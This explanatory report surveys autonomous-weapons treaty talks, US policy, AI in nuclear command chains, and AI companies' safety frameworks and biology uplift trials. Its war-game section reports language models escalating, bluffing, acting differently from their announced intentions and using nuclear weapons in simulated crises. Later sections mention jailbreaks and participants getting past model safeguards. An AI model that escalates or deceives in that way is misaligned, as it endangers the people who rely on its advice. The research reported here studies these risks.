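The next round of talks will presumably start from the elements that the expert group adopted in September. Many of them come from the 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). That version defines a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand or an army uses it only to destroy objects.

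On the last day of the September session, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected wording based on what a system was for. An army therefore could not avoid the definition by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft, or by normally flying it under manual control. The blinding-laser protocol takes the opposite approach and covers only lasers built to blind.

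In den Bosch distinguished a category of targets, within which the weapon selects what to hit, from a particular group that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as one enemy formation. By this distinction, a weapon sent after any tank is autonomous, but one sent after six particular tanks apparently is not, even if it does the final aiming.

Diplomats call the structure "two-tier" because it prohibits some systems or uses and regulates the rest. The December draft prohibits LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, that are indiscriminate by nature or that no one could use in compliance with humanitarian law. It also prohibits directing LAWS at civilians, and using them if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Most of this is already illegal with any weapon. The prohibition on unpredictable effects matters most in practice, because it makes the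 legality of an attack depend on what the attacker could know in advance.

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for every other LAWS. The campaign group Article 36 called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific duties to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft lists several such duties. A person in a responsible chain of command must assess whether an attack is legal. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, for example by learning during the operation. Operators must be able to shut it down in time, or it must be able to disable or destroy itself.

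Before deploying a weapon, governments should also review whether it is legal, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and guard against automation bias. Each government would do this for itself, and no outside body would see the results. The draft encourages governments to exchange their review practices voluntarily.

Compliance would be hard to check even with inspectors, because two identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. An army could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors left.

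### What governments took out

The draft became weaker on its way to adoption. The table shows the December version and what had changed by the end of the September session.

| Subject | December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling and transferring | Governments "shall refrain" from all three for LAWS that no one could use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted on 3 September |
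| Targets | Military objects only, within a defined perimeter | Limit on targets gone from the July draft |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Chair speaks of "control and human judgment" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Governments ensure that operators and commanders understand its limits | Governments ensure that people can understand them |

In den Bosch explained the deletion during that day's session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that governments already have. He removed the paragraph and suggested it could return in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. The loss is limited, because the paragraph covered only weapons with no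 lawful use, and few governments would admit to owning one.

The change in wording about the human role may matter more. Campaigners began with the phrase "meaningful human control". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, records that by September two organisations were holding a side event at the talks on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". If the final wording is "control and human judgment", a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human and that software may exercise control.

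The July draft had dropped the limit on targets, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for restoring it. The ICRC wanted to confine LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It also proposed a new prohibition on any LAWS that is triggered by a person's presence or has a target profile representing a person. It still urged governments to adopt the draft as a basis for a treaty.

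Turkey accepted the text with extensive reservations. It said that the elements created no new legal obligations, that "must" referred only to duties each country already had, and that nobody should read the text as requiring constant human control. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a treaty. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Austria added that further deliberation without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

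### Two invented weapons

Suppose a warship carries a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any object within three kilometres that is flying toward the ship at more than 800 kilometres an hour. The crew has only a few seconds to react to a missile, so nobody approves each burst.

This gun is a LAWS under the draft because it chooses its targets within a category, even though its purpose is defensive. It would probably pass the other tests easily, because it attacks objects in a small area at sea for seconds at a time and the crew can switch it off. The captain would still have to consider friendly aircraft and turn off the automatic mode near an airport. The December draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, and navies that have used similar guns for decades would no doubt want theirs excluded.

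Suppose an army releases 1,000 small drones over a town of 50,000 people, 200 of them enemy fighters. Each drone carries an explosive charge and looks for a sensor profile of a warm, upright shape holding something the size of a rifle. The software recognises 90 per cent of fighters and mistakes one civilian in a thousand for a fighter. After scanning everyone once, the swarm would attack 180 fighters and about 50 civilians.

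But the drones keep scanning. If they scan everybody ten times during the day, and the errors are independent, they will attack nearly all of the 200 fighters and almost 500 civilians. Each scan gives the same software another chance to be wrong, which is why the draft's limits on duration and on the number of attacks matter. Real errors would not be independent, because a man carrying a shovel may look like a fighter every time, but an army could not know the size of that effect without testing in similar towns.

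The swarm also cannot detect that a fighter has surrendered, or that a wounded one is leaning on a rifle to stand up, and attacking either is a crime. The draft would almost certainly prohibit this operation, since the army cannot anticipate and limit the effects, but it would not necessarily prohibit the drones themselves. The army might argue that it could lawfully release them for 20 minutes over a trench line from which every civilian had fled. The ICRC's proposal would make the drones illegal in both places because they target people.

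### Should a swarm count as a weapon of mass destruction?

The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in a 2020 paper for a US Air Force research centre that governments should treat armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill on a similar scale and could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has stressed how few people an attacker would need. A massacre with rifles requires many willing participants, but a handful of people could launch a very large number of drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals could buy or build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons.

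Since 1948, the UN has defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A chemical weapon counts however many people it kills. The sarin attack in Matsumoto and the chlorine attack in Douma killed far fewer people than the hypothetical swarm, which would kill nearly 700 in a day. If the number of deaths is the criterion, there is a fair case for including a large swarm.

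But those deaths depend on how many drones an army launches. One drone does about as much damage as a grenade, and there is no obvious number at which a group becomes a weapon of mass destruction. Firebombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in 1945, and governments still class them as conventional weapons. Defenders can also stop drones with nets, guns or jamming, and each drone has to reach its own victim, whereas a contagious germ spreads by itself.

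Labeling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would not ban them. Chemical and biological weapons are illegal because each has its own treaty, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons, which carry the same label. Armies that want swarms for attacking tanks and radars would oppose the label, and diplomats could spend years arguing about the threshold for applying it. It seems better to regulate scale directly, by limiting how many attacks a system may make on its own, and to prohibit drones that hunt people, regardless of how many an army launches.

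### What armies already use

Weapons with some autonomy are common in current wars, but there is little firm evidence of machines choosing people to kill. Activists told ABC News that armies had, in a few cases, used armed drones that can strike targets independently. The UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but NPR reports that people still control the drones killing civilians there and in Ukraine and Gaza, though very remotely.

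In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can lock on to a target after the pilot picks it on a screen. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone. Such a drone probably falls outside the draft definition because a person chose the target. But software that follows a chosen vehicle is not very different from software that looks for one, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to adopt drones that find their own targets.

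The best-known possible case of an autonomous attack is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed someone by itself.

A different use of AI in Gaza shows a gap in the draft. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said officers sometimes approved a name in about 20 seconds. The army disputed the account. Lavender would not be a LAWS, since people ordered the strikes, so the rules under discussion would not apply to it. If the report is accurate, officers who hurry and nearly always agree with the software add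 little human control.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Their argument has merit, because humanitarian law already obliges commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, so releasing the swarm over the town would already be illegal.

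Russia told delegates in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that each country should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also said that LAWS could make war less harmful. That is possible, since a weapon that can identify an ambulance and avoid it would be better than an unguided shell. But this argument supports only certain weapons in certain conditions, and the second tier of the draft would allow those.

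Relying on existing law is a problem because it assumes a commander knows roughly what an attack will hit. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers and then returns. A person planning a strike can check whether the soldiers are still on board, but a commander who launches a LAWS in the morning to look for such buses does not know which one it will find in the afternoon, or who will be in it. The ICRC wants to confine LAWS to targets such as tanks because their military status does not change in this way.

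Even a weapon built only for defence can act in ways its users do not expect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the classification.

Some countries also see a gap in accountability, In den Bosch told Reuters, because humanitarian law puts duties on governments and people but not on machines. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds insists that the commander remains responsible. She is right about the law, but war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who sincerely believed that the swarm would attack only fighters might not be guilty of one, and the engineers who trained the software may not have known where an army would use it.

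Campaigners sometimes overstate this accountability gap. A government has to answer for violations by its forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and the existing duties are also hard to enforce with ordinary artillery. Specific limits would make violations easier to prove. A prosecutor may never establish what a commander expected from software, but could show that a swarm with a two-hour limit flew for eight hours.

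None of this answers Hinds's other objection, that it is wrong to let an algorithm decide who dies, however well it works. Hinds told NPR that better technology cannot fix that. Someone who accepts this argument will want the ban on targeting people even if tests show that the drones make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### The American directive

While the talks continue, the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are national ones. The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva draft does, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

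The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean only deciding when and where to launch the weapon. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although people often describe it in one of these ways. Developers have to show through realistic testing that the weapon works as intended and that its operators can understand and stop it.

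The directive's main requirement is a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The hypothetical ship's gun would not need this review, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against fast attacks and do not target people. The swarm would need both approvals and could receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

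This procedure is stricter than anything in the Geneva draft, and it takes place before the weapon exists. But the department checks itself, outsiders rarely learn what it has reviewed, and a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The incentives are also changing. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before American diplomats asked for five more years of talks.

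### Anthropic's contract limits

In early 2026 the Geneva argument over whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit also arose over a Defense Department contract. The AI company Anthropic had been supplying its model Claude to the department under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not tell the armed forces how to operate.

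Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He objected that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but he did not call such weapons wrong in principle and accepted that they might be vital for defence. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a measure designed for use against foreign adversaries.

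Its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said that its contract also kept its models from directing autonomous weapons, but the published clause applies only where law or department policy requires human control. The clause cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack and which the department can change. This promise is therefore much weaker than the one Anthropic had asked for.

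Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and Hegseth's declaration, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate declaration under another law. So by mid-April Anthropic could still work for other parts of the government but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts.

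A supplier can write a limit into a contract in weeks, without the agreement of 128 governments, and can base it on what its engineers know about the product. But the limit binds only that supplier, and the customer can buy from another. Such a limit would also have little effect on most of the drones in Ukraine, which need only a small image-recognition program to follow a vehicle.

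## Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons

No government admits to letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several have promised that a person will always decide. But whoever decides depends on satellites, computers and officers to report what is happening, and most of the promises barely cover that reporting.

### From warning to launch

A missile fired from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. Detecting and checking the launch takes up some of that time, as does sending an order to fire back. A president who wants to respond before the warheads land may have less than ten minutes to decide. The American procedure has roughly five steps, and AI could be used in any of them.

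| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines; ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later | Distinguish a launch from a fire or a reflection |
| Analysis | Officers judge whether the data show an attack, and how large it is | Combine the data and estimate how likely an attack is |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president and present prepared options | Rank the options and predict the enemy's response |
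| Transmission | The president confirms his identity with a code, and the armed forces send a short coded order | Route the order around damaged links and check for forgeries |
| Execution | Crews check the order against their own codes and turn their keys | Change targets, or fire without a crew |

The Pentagon already plans to use more AI in analysis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for a network linking all the armed forces. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and uses AI mostly in the second. It also calls for connecting nuclear command to the network.

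Automating the later steps is an old idea. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the order.

The best-known failure happened at the start of the chain. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the country's warning satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust such a new system. He was partly guessing, because any missiles would still have been out of range of ground radar. The satellites had mistaken sunlight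 reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. But suppose software had done his job and passed the alarm, still marked as highly reliable, to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Andropov would have made the decision himself, so the Soviet Union would have kept any promise of human control over it. But he would have decided on false information, without hearing Petrov's doubts.

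A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the earlier steps. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack, which works out to one false alarm a century on average. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year and the system never misses one, it will give an average of ten false alarms for every real one, so a president who trusted every alarm would usually be wrong.

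Suppose a radar is added that also never misses an attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100. In 10,000 years, the two systems would agree on ten real attacks and one false alarm, so the president could be fairly confident when they agreed. But that confidence is justified only if the systems' errors are independent. If the same AI model interprets the satellite and radar data, one flaw could produce both reports, so the second would add little, and the president couldn't tell this from the briefing.

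None of this rules out AI in early warning. A modern image-recognition program might have recognised the sunlight that fooled the Soviet one.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised a human "in the loop" in similar terms. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, analysis and advice. However, each government still decides which actions are critical, and "involvement" could mean only that an officer approves a computer's assessment within seconds.

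Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on narrower wording when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was valuable because it committed China and the United States jointly. But the statement covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow software to do Petrov's job of judging whether a missile warning is real.

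The following month, the US Congress put a policy into law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorization act. The section says that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which it could do by affecting how the weapons function, affecting how orders from commanders are checked, or weakening the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section therefore protects the transmission and execution of orders fairly well. However, it has no rule on what the president is told before deciding, and it expressly supports using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

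The FY2025 NDAA's section on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement of policy with no penalty, no required test and no duty to report to Congress. This is weaker than the description in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which presents the section as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. Encode, the advocacy group behind that paper, helped develop the section.

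The UN General Assembly went furthest, though its resolution is not binding. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, "demands" human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

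The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine countries that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own promise. Their votes do not show that they want automated launches, because the resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on those weapons are reluctant to endorse.

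### The talks of 2026

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. Before then, the members of the NPT had their own chance to agree on a text at the treaty's review conference, which is held about every five years. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May.

An early draft of the conference's final document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among the supporters of wording like this. Russia called such wording unnecessary. The 21 May draft dropped it and mentioned only discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

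Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed countries want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but there is little evidence that it is true of the others. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) harshly criticizes all five nuclear powers in the treaty but reports that only Russia opposed the AI wording. The deletion had little practical effect because the conference adopted no final document. Diplomats mainly blamed a dispute over Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

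China and the United States made more progress in September, when Xi visited the White House and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting. In its account, China said that AI "must be kept under human control", which echoed the 2024 statement but did not mention nuclear weapons.

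Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional attacks, and a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But it is vaguer, since a human could be "involved" without being in control.

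China's more reserved official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports no agreement on military AI. It records only Xi's view that the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and always keep the technology under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Until one of them does, the sentence from 2024 remains their clearest agreement on nuclear weapons and AI.

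### Language models in war games

Researchers have had language models play war games to study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Each game had eight invented countries, all played by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn the models chose from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

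All five models escalated at times, often without an obvious trigger, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most likely to launch them. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No company offers such a model as an adviser, and all five are now obsolete.

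Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

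At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models often bluffed, and threats provoked escalation more often than retreat. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

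The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. It comes from only 21 games, which Payne designed around nuclear confrontation and which offered many nuclear moves. Nothing was at stake for the models, and the novels and strategy books they learned from may have made them more likely to use nuclear weapons in a story about a nuclear crisis. People also take risks in war games that they might avoid in real life. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. They found considerable overall agreement, although the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions.

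The experiments are more relevant to the advice step, where a hurried staff officer might ask a model to rank the options, because no government proposes to let a chatbot make the president's decision. Payne's result on deadlines is the most worrying for this step, because a real warning always comes with a deadline. A model that recommends restraint in an exercise without time pressure could recommend a strike when only eight minutes remain. The armed forces would have to test specifically for this change, which the Biden–Xi statement does not require.

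### Why nobody can check

Software is much harder to inspect than missile silos or warheads. Satellites can photograph silos, and American and Russian inspectors counted warheads for years under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Nuclear command systems are among a government's most secret systems, because an enemy who knew how the software worked might find a way to block a launch order or fake a warning. A government would be taking a serious risk if it let inspectors examine that software to confirm that AI had no part in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

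Even with full access, inspectors could confirm little. As with autonomous drones, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Inspectors also cannot reliably predict what a large AI model will do by examining its weights. Whether a person has real control also depends partly on habits and training. Officers who question every alarm have more control than officers who press the approval button without thinking, even if their countries have installed the same equipment.

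The new US–China dialogue does not attempt any of this. Lonergan notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification and suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. That seems the right standard. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. A channel for warnings about AI incidents could prevent a similar mistake if the warnings reach the people monitoring for attacks.

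Even without verification, a declaration also gives a country's own officers and engineers a reason to refuse a design that removes the human step, and American lawmakers can ask the Pentagon how it is complying with Section 1638. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the promise, since few would willingly hand their most important power to a machine.

Those reasons could weaken in a crisis. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want such a system, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. It would gain this credibility only if it told its enemies about the system, so this kind of automation might become public. A government that automated its warning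 analysis to save time would have no such reason to reveal it.

Governments could make their promises more informative without showing anyone their code. They could state which steps a person must perform, whether satellite and radar warnings pass through separate software, and how often crews practise rejecting a false alarm. Outsiders could not confirm all of this, but defectors, leaks and observed exercises might expose a lie. Resolution 80/23 calls for a modest version of this, with governments publishing their policies and voluntarily reporting on how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security".

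## Company danger thresholds and the experiments behind them

AI companies have also written rules for themselves. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on what safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the European Union, California and New York now require large developers to publish them.

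### How a framework works

Suppose a company worries that its newly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff first describe a route to disaster, such as a biology graduate using the model to grow and spread a known virus. They then set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model would make that route much easier. Next they test the model, usually in a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous questions, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

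If the model falls well short of the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary protections. If it reaches the threshold, or if the tests are inconclusive, the company has to add stronger safeguards before release. To prevent misuse, companies run *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read each question and answer and block dangerous ones. They also pay outsiders to look for *jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing a request that get past the classifiers. To prevent theft, they restrict access to the model's weights, since a thief could use them to run the model without any classifiers.

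Anthropic loosely modeled its original "AI Safety Levels" on the containment levels of biology laboratories, which work much like Asilomar's four levels of risk. Biologists at Asilomar could sort experiments by where the DNA came from, whereas an AI developer has to test what its model can do, and those tests are still crude.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

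| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "High" level: model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Response | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, searches for jailbreaks, stronger security | Safeguards before release, and security during development |
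| New weapons | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such work | "Critical" level: model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can complete the whole process with laboratory tools and no human help |
| Response | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
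| Who decides | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Under the CBRN level it set in September 2025, a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The April revision, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers.

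None of these definitions specifies how much uplift is too much, so whoever reads the test results must decide what counts as "significantly" or "meaningful." The companies are more precise about the harm. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

They also fix a point of comparison. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice using the tools of 2021. Suppose each year's models raised a novice's small chance of success by half over the year before. No release would look alarming compared with the previous year's models, but after five years the chance would be more than seven times as high as at the start. A company would see that increase only by comparing against a fixed baseline.

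OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological dangers but has set no threshold for them, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, switched on the safeguards it had planned for a model that could help novices make biological weapons. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required these safeguards unless a model was "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was far enough away.

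In one experiment, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that uplift below 2.8 times would be acceptable and that uplift of five times would add significant risk, so the model passed. But each group had only eight to ten members, and each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or higher than 6.

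OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated the product as having reached OpenAI's High level in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies therefore acted without knowing whether the danger was real, which few legislatures would do. That was reasonable because the precaution had fairly minor drawbacks. The filters block some legitimate questions from biologists, but the companies could still sell the models. If their only option had been to withdraw a finished product, they would have found it much harder to keep "we cannot rule it out" as their standard.

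### What the experiments have found

Researchers measure uplift in three main ways, and the results have been less alarming the closer the test came to real laboratory work.

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous capabilities is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. The questions were hard, so the experts' low score does not mean they were bad at their jobs. An exam measures only what the model knows, not how much it would help a novice, who may not know which question to ask or may not understand the answer.

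Trials with people address part of that problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

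The models often did better alone than when novices were using them, so the participants weren't drawing on the models' full abilities. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But ten people are a small sample for conclusions about novices in general, and the trial didn't require any laboratory work.

AISI got a similar result with a more practical written task. It reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus in the laboratory.

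*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work needed to carry out such a plan. Researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience four hours of training in the use of AI models, then put them in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other half had only the internet.

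Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

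The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Still, about 19 out of 20 beginners failed even with the best models of mid-2025 and no filters, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could by then turn just anyone into a virologist.

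### Why the results disagree, and how fast they date

Exams and written plans test knowledge that already exists as text, which language models handle best. In a laboratory, a beginner also needs steady hands and has to notice that something looks wrong before asking about it. Mistakes there are more serious than in an exam, because a contaminated culture can set the work back a week.

Researchers can also miss uplift when a process has many steps. If a process has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 to about 8 per cent. Success becomes about two and a half times as likely, but a trial would need several hundred participants to detect the difference reliably. A government should therefore worry about modest gains on single steps, even if hardly anyone in the trial completes the whole process.

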